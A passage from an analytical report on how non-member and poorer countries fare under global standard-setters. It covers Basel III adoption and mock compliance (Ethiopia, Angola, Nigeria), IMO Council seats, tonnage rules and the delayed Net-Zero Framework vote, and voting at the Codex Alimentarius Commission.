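Members don't always adopt the standards on time either. The final parts of Basel III were due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but on 30 September 2025 the Basel Committee reported only that most members had published rules to implement them.

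### Why a country adopts without a seat

*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones 2020) brings together studies of ten countries and the West African monetary union, based partly on interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts. Only three of the eleven cases had implemented any part of Basel II or III in 2015, but ten had by January 2019. Jones finds that worry about bank failures was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards, and that the pressure came from foreign supervisors, investors, international lenders and other regulators.

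A bank that wants to open a branch abroad may ask its own regulator to adopt Basel III. The host country's supervisor doesn't know how well the bank's home country oversees its banks, and finding out would take time. If the home country applies Basel III, the supervisor has a familiar standard to judge it by. Something like this happened in Pakistan, where politicians and regulators promoted Basel II and the country's large banks then championed Basel III as they expanded abroad. By January 2019, Pakistan had implemented 14 of a possible 18 parts of Basel II and III, more than any other case in the book.

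Foreign banks already operating in a country had less effect than Jones expected. They usually adapted to local practice rather than lobbying for complex rules that their local rivals would struggle to afford. In Tarsia, the foreign lenders who ask for Basel ratios would therefore matter more than the foreign group that owns the country's largest bank.

Governments also adopt the standards to reassure investors. In January 2016, three days after economic sanctions were lifted, the governor of Iran's central bank announced that the country would move quickly to the latest Basel rules. Rwanda's government adopted the standards to help make Kigali a financial centre. In Ghana, progress depended on which party held office. The New Patriotic Party pushed the standards because it wanted the country to become a financial hub for West Africa. The National Democratic Congress did not prioritise them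 because it cared more about directing credit to productive industries.

A country's banks may also need correspondent banks, which handle cross-border payments for them. According to the World Bank, the number of these relationships fell by about 30% worldwide between 2011 and 2022, and by about 60% on average in the Pacific islands that lost the most. The risk of such losses gives supervisors a strong reason to make their banking systems look well regulated. But the World Bank attributes the Pacific losses mainly to small payment volumes and gaps in anti-money-laundering controls, which Basel capital rules would do little to fix.

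The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against the Basel Core Principles, which cover matters such as licensing banks and protecting supervisors from political interference. A country can follow these without adopting Basel II or III. In 2011 the two institutions and the Financial Stability Board advised countries with few international links or too few supervisors to focus on the Core Principles first. In practice, the advice has been less consistent. The IMF strongly encouraged the central bank of the West African monetary union to adopt Basel II and III, although the region's financial sector was weak and poorly connected to the rest of the world. The central bank adopted them in 2016.

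Regulators also copy each other. They meet at international conferences, train together and share the supervision of banks that operate in several countries. Bolivia had little obvious need to impress outsiders, since its government was left-wing and its banks worked mainly at home. But its regulators belonged to international networks, and they wrote a wide range of Basel rules into a 2013 financial law. Politicians added their own instructions on lending to the same law, and by 2019 Bolivia had implemented only five parts of the standards.

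Supervisors give more flattering reasons for adopting the standards. The World Bank and Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) summarises answers from 90 jurisdictions, some of them Committee members. Jurisdictions that applied standards in full gave the resilience of their banks as the main reason. They gave less weight to keeping correspondent banks, reassuring foreign supervisors and improving credit ratings.

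Officials have an obvious reason to rank safety first in a survey run partly by the Committee, whereas Jones promised interviewees anonymity. Jones also studied only low- and lower-middle-income countries, which made up just a quarter of the survey's respondents, and a rich country with complicated banks has more to gain from complicated rules. For poor countries, Jones's account is more convincing.

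### Ethiopia's refusal and reversal

Ethiopia, which used Basel I, was the one case that had implemented no part of Basel II or III by January 2019. In *Ethiopia*, Weis attributes this mainly to the government's wish to control credit. Ministers wanted to steer loans towards industry, as several East Asian governments had done while their economies grew. This conflicted with Basel rules, which are based on the assumption that markets decide who gets a loan. Private Ethiopian banks profited from the exclusion of foreign banks and had no wish to expand abroad, so they didn't ask for the standards either. Donors and the IMF had introduced Ethiopian supervisors to Basel II and III, but the supervisors saw little use for them.

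Ethiopia's government then decided to let foreign banks in. Central Banking's *Ethiopia’s liberalisation paves way for banking consolidation* describes the law, passed by the lower house in December 2024, that gave the central bank power to supervise them. In April 2025 officials sent commercial banks draft capital rules modelled on Basel II and III, and the central bank issued the final directive in November. The directive requires total capital of 11% of risk-weighted assets, compared with Basel III's minimum of 8%, and gives banks until 31 December 2026 to comply.

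Officials told Addis Fortune (2025) that the rules would help banks meet international standards and withstand shocks, and didn't present them as a condition of foreign investment. Ethiopian regulators had also long planned to move slowly towards global standards. Still, Ethiopia did without Basel II for two decades while its banking sector was closed, and adopted it within a year of opening the sector.

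### Adoption on paper

Mock compliance means adopting a standard on paper but not applying it in practice. For example, a Tarsian bank might have loans of 100, all with a risk weight of 100%, and capital of 10. It would report a capital ratio of 10%, above the 8% minimum. If borrowers then stop repaying loans worth 8 and the bank records the loss, its capital falls to 2 and its ratio to about 2%, and the supervisor has to close it or find it new money. If the supervisor instead lets the bank keep listing those loans as good, the bank still reports 10%. A survey of rulebooks would count Tarsia as an adopter in both cases, because its rulebook is the same.

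The best-known evidence comes from East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Western governments and the IMF blamed the crisis largely on poor regulation, and most governments in the region pledged to adopt international standards. In *Governing finance*, Walter (2008) studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, none of which then belonged to the Committee, and found varying degrees of mock compliance in all four. Real enforcement would have been very expensive for companies and banks weakened by the crisis. It was also politically difficult, because families owned many of the firms and stood to lose from stricter rules.

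Outsiders had trouble seeing the gap between a country's written rules and its practice. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, looked for published IMF and World Bank assessments of nine East Asian economies. By February 2004 only Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea had published one on banking supervision. China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no assessments of any kind. Without a report, investors had little to go on except the written rules, though a missing report doesn't prove that a country was ignoring them, and the United States was slow to publish too. Walter also doubts that the IMF and World Bank had much interest in exposing how often their members fell short.

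In three of the eleven cases in Jones, regulators adopted Basel standards but did not fully enforce them, for different reasons. Nigerian regulators wanted Basel II, but strict enforcement could have forced them to intervene in several fragile banks. Angola's banks lent to political insiders, often without collateral, so the people who benefited opposed real supervision. But the country needed to keep its links to foreign banks after a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009, so it issued rules and left them largely unenforced. In Vietnam, reformers and conservatives in the ruling party disagreed about the standards, and supervisors were lenient with banks that didn't meet them.

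Hohl and colleagues checked their survey answers against published laws and regulations, which can confirm that a rule exists but not that anyone applies it. Some of the 60 Basel III countries may therefore be mock compliers. Nobody can say how many, because Jones didn't choose the eleven cases at random. Members have practised mock compliance too. The Addis Ababa lawyer Hassen Mama Muse writes in an allAfrica commentary, *Ethiopia's Banking Sector Transition to Basel II and III*, that supervisors let banks report acceptable capital ratios during Japan's banking crisis when the banks were in effect insolvent.

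Mock compliance weakens the case for a club more than a low adoption rate would. A foreign lender who sees that Tarsia has no Basel rules can charge more or stay away, but one who trusts rules that exist only on paper may lend to a bank that is about to fail.

### Rules for somebody else's banks

The Committee designs its standards for banks that operate across borders. A clerk could have calculated a bank's required capital by hand under Basel I, but a large bank may need more than 200 million calculations under Basel II. Jones notes that poor countries usually struggle with this complexity rather than the level of capital, since many of them already required more than the Basel minimum.

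Basel II's simpler method relies on credit ratings, which few Ethiopian companies have. Writing in allAfrica, Hassen expects most loans to these companies to get the standard risk weight for unrated borrowers, which could be as high as 100% or 150%. At an 11% capital requirement and a 100% weight, a loan of 10 million birr to a coffee exporter would need 1.1 million birr in capital. Government bonds may need little or none, so banks might lend to the government instead. The rule requiring longer-term funding is also hard to meet where banks have no developed capital market to borrow from.

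The unfairness is clearest in how members treat their own small banks. Committee standards apply only to internationally active banks, and Hohl and colleagues report that members generally apply them in full to banks with balance sheets of more than 20 to 30 billion euros. In 2008 Ethiopia's banks had combined assets of about 7 billion dollars. A poor country that applies the full standards to every bank may therefore demand more of a small lender than the United States or Brazil would.

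DEGRP's *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* reports Griffith-Jones and Gottschalk's view that regulators have to strike a balance, because too few rules risk a crisis and rules applied too aggressively leave banks little room to support growth. *Global banking rules are failing emerging markets* (Songwe, Frazer and Henry, 2025) makes its case in the context of the large investments that developing countries need in infrastructure, technology, health and education.

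The usual reply is that non-members can choose which parts to adopt, and most do. The Philippines, for example, changed the capital requirements for loans to small and medium-sized firms so that banks would keep making them. In 2019 the Committee and its consultative group said that non-members could use rules that were broadly consistent with the principles of the Basel standards.

But choosing well takes skilled staff, which poor countries lack. In the joint survey by the World Bank and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, some supervisors said adapting the rules had raised compliance costs and put more strain on their staff, although more said it had eased the burden. Fewer than a quarter of those using adapted rules had assessed whether those rules worked.

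Countries can also choose the lenient parts. In the 2018 survey, 40 of the Basel III countries let banks use their own risk models. Six of them had the leverage ratio as a safeguard, and another 24, all European, had a floor on the capital requirements the models produced. The other ten had neither protection.

A country that adopts the standards to impress foreigners has less freedom to adapt them, since investors may take any departure as a sign of weakness. Adopting only some of the standards also doesn't protect a country from the effects of rules that other countries apply to their own banks. Jones cites a 2008 chapter by Stephany Griffith-Jones and Avinash Persaud on Basel II's pro-cyclical impact on emerging markets, which is its tendency to make their booms and slumps larger.

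Suppose a European bank has lent 100 million to companies in Tarsia at a risk weight of 100%, so it needs 8 million in capital. If a recession in Tarsia makes the borrowers riskier and the weight rises to 150%, the same loans need 12 million. A bank that can't spare another 4 million must cut that lending to about 67 million, just when Tarsian companies most need credit. Tarsia can't opt out, because the rule binds the European bank and not the Tarsian supervisor. Basel III added buffers of extra capital for bad times, which should soften the effect, but Tarsia had no vote on those either.

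### What the Committee offers non-members

Non-members give early views mainly through the Basel Consultative Group. Officials from the South African Reserve Bank and an association of supervisors from offshore financial centres co-chair it. The Basel Committee lists authorities from 47 countries in the group, along with 13 regional and international bodies. Sixteen of the 47 countries also have seats on the Committee itself, and the other 31 do not.

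Six of the 31 are African: Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tunisia. The West African monetary union takes part through its central bank, and regional associations represent some others. Pakistan, which implemented more of the standards than any other country in Jones's book, has no place of its own.

The Basel Committee admits some non-members to its working groups as observers, holds a conference for supervisors from around the world every two years, and supports regional meetings and the Financial Stability Institute's work. These arrangements give supervisors early warning of new rules and help in applying them.

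They seem to give outsiders much less influence over the rules themselves. Jones describes the consultative group as dominated by developed countries and argues that the Committee should consider poorer countries' needs while drafting, instead of leaving the regulators with the fewest staff to adapt the finished text. The 2019 statement on adapting the rules was useful to those regulators, but it came two years after the Committee completed Basel III.

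### What outsiders need from members

Non-members adopt Basel standards mainly when they need something that members, or the banks and investors in members' territory, can grant or refuse, such as a licence for a foreign branch, a correspondent account or a loan. Most of these come from a few countries. More than 150 countries hold less than a tenth of the world's liquid financial assets between them, according to Jones, while the United States, China and Japan are home to 37 of the 100 largest banks. An Ethiopian bank looking for foreign capital will therefore find few sources that disregard Basel ratios.

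Bolivia is a partial exception. Its regulators adopted rules without much need for foreign approval, but they carried out only some of their plan. Angola depended on foreign banks and still left most of its rules unenforced, since foreigners could read its regulations more easily than they could inspect its loans. A club that wants outsiders to apply its standards therefore needs a way to check compliance, as well as something they need that it can withhold. If members controlled nothing that Tarsia needed, its supervisor could judge the rules only on their merits, which are doubtful for a country with small domestic banks.

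## Does a seat in a universal body bring influence? The International Maritime Organization

Tarsia had no vote on the Basel rules that its banks now follow. At IMO it could vote as soon as it accepted the organisation's convention, and its vote would count as much as China's. But a country's tonnage, the total size of the ships registered under its flag, affects how much it pays, when a treaty takes effect and who can stop an amendment. Economic power also matters. The United States isn't one of the ten largest flag states, yet it has helped to delay IMO's main climate rule since 2025.

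### Elections to the Council

IMO had 176 member states and three associate members in November 2025, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *IMO Assembly to elect new Council, set strategic directions* (2025). Associate members, which are territories, can't vote in the Assembly or sit on the Council, according to an older text of the convention reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission.

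All member states belong to the committees that write safety and pollution rules, so states compete for the 40 seats on the Council. According to the Maritime Executive's *IMO Council Elections Heat Up* (2025), a calculation settles the ten seats for shipping services and the ten for seaborne trade, leaving a real election only for the 20 seats that reflect other maritime interests and regional balance.

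But members can reject a candidate in the first group too, as they did on 28 November 2025, when Russia tried to regain the Council seat it had lost after invading Ukraine. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Council 2026-2027 Elected Setting Stage for Work on Key Issues* (2025) reports that 48 countries sought the 40 seats and that Russia was the only candidate in the shipping-services group to lose. The British government said it had lobbied other members to keep Russia out, according to MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025).

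The shipping-services seats don't follow fleet size closely either. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) lists the ten largest flags as China, Greece, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama. Only China, Greece, Japan, Liberia and Panama hold shipping-services seats. The other five seats went to Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Marshall Islands has no seat in any group.

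Twenty-six candidates stood for the last 20 seats. Belgium, Nigeria and South Africa replaced Bangladesh, Denmark and Kenya, while Oman, Pakistan and Thailand lost. Oman shares control of the shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz with Iran, which The Maritime Executive had given as a reason to elect it. In July 2026 the Council spent a day and a half debating how to protect such lanes and condemned Iran for restricting passage through the strait (InterManager's *IMO Council, 137th Session* (2026)), a decision on which Oman had no vote.

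### How the Council grew

IMO's founders reserved the whole Council for states with large shipping or trading interests. As former colonies joined, members voted several times to change this. The dates and seat numbers below come from IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, except for the division of the 52 seats, which comes from gCaptain.

| Amendment adopted | In force | Council seats | Seats for shipping and trade | Share |
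|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, 1948 | 1958 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 1964 | 1967 | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 1974 | 1978 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 1979 | 1984 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| 1993 | 2002 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 2021 | Not yet | 52 | 24 | 46% |

The 1974 resolution stated that developing countries had become a large part of the membership and that the governing bodies didn't reflect this. The 2021 amendments would go a little further by giving the regional group a majority for the first time. They would also lengthen terms from two years to four.

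The 2021 amendments will take effect only if 118 states, two thirds of the current members, accept them. The United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* lists 35 acceptances, most recently Oman's in December 2025. In July 2026 the Council was still supporting efforts to bring the amendments into force.

Most governments seem not to have got round to accepting the wider Council. In the shipping-services group, whose members have the safest seats, only Greece and Norway have accepted, but African states have been slow too. Congo is the only one to have accepted, although African countries could expect to gain from a larger regional group. Members that want a wider Council can therefore win the vote in London and still wait years for the seats.

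### Liberia and Panama go to court

The dispute over whether a large register makes a country a shipping power began at the organisation's first Assembly, in January 1959. Liberia and Panama both had open registries, which accepted foreign-owned ships. Opponents called these "flags of convenience".

The convention at that time gave safety work to a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 elected members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The Secretary-General gave the Assembly a list of members ranked by registered tonnage, with Liberia third and Panama eighth. The United Kingdom proposed voting on the countries one at a time, in the order of the list. The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) records that Liberia lost by 11 votes to 14, with three abstentions,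 and Panama by 9 to 14, with five abstentions.

The British delegate argued that ships had "really to belong" to a country for it to count as an owner, and that neither country could contribute much to maritime safety. The Dutch delegate agreed that a country's registered tonnage might be no measure of its importance as a shipowner. The United States replied that the convention required the Assembly to elect the eight largest shipowners automatically. It also objected to excluding two countries that together had 15% of the world's active fleet.

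At Liberia's suggestion, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had formed the committee lawfully. On 8 June 1960 the Court answered, by nine votes to five, that it had not. The majority reasoned that the article was meant to guarantee the largest fleets a majority on the committee, and that the guarantee would be worthless if the Assembly could decide for itself which fleets were the largest. An objective measure was therefore necessary. They called registered tonnage "practical, certain and capable of easy application" and noted that the Assembly had already used it under other articles, including the one on sharing expenses. The Court's president, Helge Klaestad, dissented, arguing that a country had to have an important interest in maritime safety and, separately, be one of the largest shipowners.

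The case shows that a seat rule can help a small country when it includes a test that judges can apply, since Liberia won even though it had been outvoted. But the British also had a point, because the easiest measure to apply gave a country a seat on the safety committee for ships that foreigners owned, regardless of what its officials knew about safety.

Members then changed the rule twice. A 1965 amendment enlarged the committee to 16 and had the Assembly elect eight of them from the ten largest shipowning states, so the Assembly could again leave out two of those ten. In 1974 members replaced the whole article with a single line that opened the committee to all member states. Since that change took effect in 1978, even members with no ships have had a seat.

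### Where tonnage still counts

IMO charges its members mainly by fleet size, an arrangement it describes as unique in the UN system. Under the 1959 formula, each member paid a small basic sum linked to its UN contribution, plus one share for every 1,000 tons of shipping. Liberia's register was approaching 300 million gross tons in November 2025, about 45 million more than its nearest rival, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Retains Crown As World's Largest Shipping Registry*. Under that formula Liberia would owe nearly 300,000 shares, compared with 3,000 for a country with three million tons. *The cheque's in the post* (Lloyd's List) describes contributions as still depending on a state's economy and fleet. Members are due to pay a total of £38 million for 2026 (MarineLink).

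Hemmings, a campaigner at Transport & Environment, argues in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that this arrangement makes it harder for IMO to deal with climate change. Hemmings points out that the six largest flag States had more than half of the world's tonnage but only 0.5% of its economic output. Paying more doesn't bring extra votes, but it could make officials reluctant to offend a large contributor, though Hemmings's figures alone can't show that this happens.

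The effect of tonnage is much clearer when a new treaty needs to take effect. The pollution treaty MARPOL needed at least 15 states whose fleets together made up half of the world's gross tonnage. According to Shipping Australia (2025), seven flag States account for about 58.4% of the world fleet: Japan, Greece and five open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama). If MARPOL were a new treaty, those seven and any eight others could bring it into force. Every other country in the world could accept it without them and reach only 41.6%. (The figure of 58.4% is for deadweight, the weight a ship can carry, while the treaty counts gross tonnage, which measures volume, so the exact shares would differ a little.)

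This kind of threshold is sensible, since a shipping treaty accepted only by countries without ships would do little for safety, but it can cause long delays. InterManager reports that a 2012 agreement on fishing vessels will take effect in February 2027, and a 2010 protocol on compensation for spills of hazardous cargo in November 2027. Once in force, a treaty can come to cover almost all shipping. MARPOL has 161 parties with 98.61% of world tonnage, according to The Nautical Institute's *The IMO*.

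Governments gained influence over IMO from the start by holding back acceptance. In the 1950s some feared that it would interfere with their shipping industries, while others thought the few countries that dominated shipping had written the convention for their own benefit. Many that joined attached declarations limiting the organisation to technical matters, and several hinted that they would leave if it went further. By the time of the first Assembly, IMO had in effect lost the power to deal with commercial questions.

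Tonnage also matters under tacit acceptance. A MARPOL amendment fails if parties with half of the world's tonnage object to it, or if a third of the parties do, whatever the size of their fleets. MARPOL has 161 parties, so 54 countries with hardly any ships could block an amendment. The seven large flags could also block one by themselves.

### Who speaks for a ship?

People who say that "shipping interests" dominate IMO could mean any of several groups, whose interests often conflict. Suppose a Greek family owns a tanker, registers it in Liberia and uses it to carry Saudi oil to Germany. Liberia is the flag State, so the tanker adds to Liberia's tonnage. Greece will probably hear from the owners before an important vote. Saudi Arabia and Germany, as trading states, care about the cost of the voyage. The family may also belong to a shipowners' association with its own observers at IMO. The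 owner can accept a charge on fuel if every competitor pays it, but an oil exporter may not want the charge at all.

The ten largest flags have about 70% of the world's commercial fleet, and five of them are open registries. Some flag States leave much of their work to private companies. An American firm, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry, runs Liberia's register under contract. Governments choose their own delegates to IMO and can include company staff, so it may be hard to tell whose views a delegation represents.

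Companies also take part openly, through their associations. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents owners and operators of more than 80% of the world's merchant fleet, co-sponsored a proposed MARPOL amendment with governments (PortNews). Few legislatures would let a trade association co-sponsor a bill. In July 2026 the Council considered 12 applications for consultative status, which lets an organisation attend as an observer. It accepted an association for electric vessels, a research centre for zero-carbon shipping and SEA-LNG, a coalition promoting liquefied natural gas as a fuel. It gave The Ocean Foundation, an environmental group, only provisional status, for up to two years.

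Outsiders can now at least see more of the debate. IMO livestreamed the July session to the public in six languages, and InterManager, a ship managers' association, wrote a 17-page account of it. A donor-financed trust fund pays for delegates from poorer countries, especially small islands and the least developed countries, to attend climate meetings, though the Council warned of rising travel costs and asked for more money. China opened a permanent mission to IMO in 2025. Permanent staff can follow the drafts all year, which gives them an advantage over delegates who fly in for a week.

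A large register doesn't protect a flag State from the countries its ships visit. Panama's seat at the IMO let it challenge China in public over ship detentions, but China still controlled inspections in its own ports. At the July Council, Panama complained that inspectors there had begun detaining its ships at an unusual rate during a trade dispute. In one month, it said, Panamanian ships accounted for more than half of all detentions in the region. China answered that the inspections followed fatal collisions with fishing boats and that it was not singling out any flag. Panama disputed the accident figures and asked the Council to have a sub-committee look at how countries in the region use their inspection powers.

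### What the largest flags couldn't pass

In early 2025, when governments were negotiating a climate rule for ships, Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta, the Bahamas, Greece and Japan, all among the largest flags, backed a flat levy on emissions. So did ICS, most of Europe and several Pacific islands. PortNews lists 47 states behind the proposal. The coalition did not get its levy, which suggests that domination by the large flags and the shipping industry does not fully explain the IMO's decisions.

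A seat at IMO did not bring influence in the 2025 talks on an emissions charge. In April, IMO's environment committee agreed on a charge that would not apply to every ton emitted, and early analyses projected that it would raise less than supporters had hoped (Table.Media's *IMO climate levy* (2025)). Each party to MARPOL has one vote, and an amendment needs two thirds of those voting. If 106 countries voted, 47 supporters would be 24 votes short. Countries with more than half of the world's tonnage might have been able to block an amendment, but their tonnage did not help them pass one.

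Tonnage gives the large flag states a possible veto if they act together, but they don't always do so. Liberia supported the levy and later opposed the compromise that replaced it. Greece and Malta, both EU members, threatened to leave the common European position.

### The net-zero vote of October 2025

The compromise was the Net-Zero Framework. It would have set two limits each year, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy in a ship's fuel. Ships that missed a limit would buy "remedial units", priced according to how far they fell short. The money would go into a fund to reward ships using very clean fuels and to help developing countries. Island states had wanted the flat levy, so the framework was already a concession for them, but they stood to gain something from the fund.

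IMO approves a draft amendment first and adopts it at a later meeting, after governments have had time to study it. In April 2025, 63 states, including China, India, Brazil, Japan and the EU countries, voted to approve the framework, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. If the same 63 had later voted to adopt it, 32 votes against would have blocked it.

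The United States worked hard to prevent that. It threatened tariffs and port taxes before the October meeting, and the day before the vote President Trump attacked the plan online as a "Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) describes growing reports of bullying and says efforts to change delegates' minds continued through lunch on the last day. Andrew Forrest, founder of the mining company Fortescue, wrote to negotiators about "intimidatory tactics" and offered to support any country facing threats (MarineLink's *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds* (2025)).

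On 17 October delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. gCaptain reports that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called for the vote, while Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) names Saudi Arabia as the proposer. According to Argus, some of the 57 states had voted for the framework in April.

The voting rules favoured delay. Postponement passed with 57 of 106 votes (54%), but adoption would have needed two thirds, or 71. The 49 who wanted to continue would have had to win over 22 of the 57. The Maritime Executive reports that supporters of adoption feared a narrow win, because states with more than half of the tonnage could still have objected in writing.

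American threats probably frightened some small countries, since a government that depends on exports to the United States has more to lose from a tariff than from another year without a shipping rule. But nobody has shown how many votes the threats changed, and they may not explain the whole result. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also opposed the framework, and as oil producers they had obvious reasons to. Liberia may have disliked the framework because it was not the levy Liberia had asked for. Governments with no firm view could also see a delay as a way to avoid a fight.

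Even so, the usual idea of influence at IMO doesn't explain the vote very well. The American threats were about access to a large market, and would have been just as frightening without a US seat on the Council. Drezner's argument that global rules work only when great powers agree seems to fit better. China and the European Union were on one side and the United States was on the other, and equal votes couldn't settle their dispute.

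### Another year of talks

Supporters spent the next year trying to save the framework. It came through talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In November, most of the states that spoke in a working group still wanted the two limits, the central fund and the cash reward for clean fuels. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and produced a summary, but some members objected to giving even that formal recognition (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026).

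Some delegations also argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution didn't allow any compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). This recalls the 1950s, when governments accepted IMO's founding convention on the understanding that the organisation would stay out of commercial matters. A state can resist a rule without having to win the argument over its merits by denying that the organisation has the power to make it.

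The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026. IMO had reserved the last day to resume the postponed session and vote on the framework, but on the opening morning it gave that day to the ordinary meeting instead. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez explained afterwards that members wanted a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certificates the rule would need (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

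Dominguez has a practical point, because flag States would have to certify ships and ports would have to check them. A rule that large countries refused to apply might work badly even with two thirds of the votes. But waiting for unity gives the reluctant states more power than the voting rules do. In the five-state example, a majority could adopt a standard of 7 against the wishes of the states at 3 and 1. If the majority won't vote without them, the standard moves down towards 1, just as it would under consensus.

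The talks went roughly in that direction. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline that members accepted as the basis for further negotiation. The outline replaces the two limits with one, which would split in two at an unstated later date, and leaves the new targets open. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

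The outline adds an option based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company that missed its target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and earn a return. One delegate told Carbon Brief that companies would choose profitable projects, so small islands would be "the last to benefit". If that is right, the islands could lose much of what they had gained in exchange for giving up the levy.

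The shipowners didn't get what they wanted either. ICS said it was disappointed, as it had been in 2025, because companies need to know the rules before they spend billions on ships and fuels. It also wants a single IMO charge to replace regional ones, so that owners don't pay twice for the same emissions. The longer IMO takes, the more likely governments are to write their own rules.

Members plan to negotiate the new text in April 2027 and could adopt it in October, according to Naharnet's *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (2026). Tonga warned in a statement attached to the draft that delegates may only be putting off "the major fights". The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and warns that the others may concede too much to win them over.

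Tuvalu's minister, Simon Kofe, said that his country was prepared to take the matter to the International Court of Justice or the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Liberia's success at the Court in 1960 offers Tuvalu only limited encouragement. Liberia could point to an article that entitled the largest fleets to seats, and the judges could apply it using a list of tonnages. Nothing in IMO's convention entitles Tuvalu to a carbon price, so it would have to rely on states' more general duties to protect the climate and the sea.

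## Do equal votes and paid participation give poorer countries a say? The Codex Alimentarius Commission

At IMO, a large fleet can help a country block an amendment or bring a treaty into force, but at Codex, even a country that exports a tenth of the world's food gets no extra vote, reserved seat or veto. Donors also paid for two decades to help poorer members take part in Codex. If a universal technical body can give poor countries real influence, Codex should be one of the likelier places to find it.

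Poorer countries have supplied the deciding votes in some of the closest disputes at Codex, but those disputes were mostly between the United States and Europe. Poorer countries have had more trouble getting the evidence behind standards to cover their own crops and diets.

### Members and votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission has 188 member countries and one member organisation, the European Union (Codex, *Who we are*). A country can qualify through membership of either FAO or WHO, which became important when the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Before the withdrawal took effect, Fortin wrote in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation* that it was unclear whether the country could continue to take part in Codex.

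In practice, the United States kept its seat. The veterinary drug committee, which an American official chairs, scheduled its March meeting for Minneapolis, according to USDA's *Codex Federal Register Notices and Public Meetings*. In May the U.S. Codex Office's *Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2026) named a delegate to the July session. At that session, members made the United States a co-chair of a new working group. FAO membership is enough to belong to Codex, so a government can leave WHO, the other parent agency, without losing its vote on food standards.

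The loss of money may do more damage. JECFA, a joint FAO/WHO expert committee, assesses food additives and veterinary drugs before Codex sets limits for them. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported that a fall in donations had forced JECFA to cut back, and that WHO might have to assess fewer additives. The United States had also stopped funding WHO during its year of notice. Unlike a country with its own toxicologists, Tarsia can't manage without JECFA even for a while.

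The EU votes in place of its member states, so before each meeting the EU or its members must declare in writing which of them will vote on each item. If all 27 member states had been present in July 2026, when 119 countries attended, the EU could have cast nearly a quarter of the votes. It can't hold office or vote in elections. No other regional bloc has joined, so African or Caribbean governments that want to vote together have to arrange it informally.

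Most standards never come to a vote. A member that dislikes a draft can keep objecting and hold it up, or let it pass and have a reservation recorded in the report. Thailand raised concerns in July 2026 about guidelines for "may contain nuts" labels and similar warnings, but the Commission still adopted the guidelines. According to Keller and Heckman's *Codex Alimentarius*, Thailand doubted that small businesses could use the proposed test for when a warning is needed, and pointed out that the laboratory methods were largely proprietary and not widely accessible.

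### Who runs the committees

Members usually settle most of a draft in a specialised committee before it reaches the full Commission. Any member can join a worldwide committee, but the Commission designates one government to run it, appoint its chair and pay its operating costs. USDA's *U.S. Codex Program Officials* (2025) lists American chairs for two important committees, on food hygiene and on residues of veterinary drugs.

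The cost of hosting Codex meetings prevents many countries from doing so. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Alimentarius 2022* (2022) and *Codex Alimentarius 2023* (2023) name 15 countries between them as hosts of meetings over two years. Ecuador, Fiji, Kazakhstan and Uganda were among them, but they hosted regional committees, whose operating costs the Codex budget covers. Eight of the other 11 were rich countries, and the remaining three were China, India and Mexico.

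India's experience suggests that a poorer country can use a committee to get standards adopted if it can afford to host one. In July 2012 India proposed a committee on spices. Several delegations, including the United States, wanted a clearer scope, but the Commission set up the committee a year later with India as host. In July 2026 the Commission adopted standards for vanilla, large cardamom, coriander and curry leaves. Few other poor countries have a government as large as India's or as many officials to spare.

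Asking for a regional standard is a cheaper route. If most members in a region want one, only they and the region's other members may vote on it, though everyone can comment on the draft. The Near East members used this rule in 2012 to start work on a standard for date paste. The United States would have preferred a worldwide standard because countries outside the region also trade date paste, but the Near East members replied that the expertise was in their region.

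Members choose committee hosts by equal vote, but that helps only countries able to run for the role. In July 2026 Norway gave up hosting the committee on fish after 60 years. Spain beat South Korea in a secret ballot to replace it. Keller and Heckman report that Spain would rather hold the meetings in person, ideally with an option to join online. For a ministry that can't pay for flights, being able to join online will probably matter more than which of the two countries hosts.

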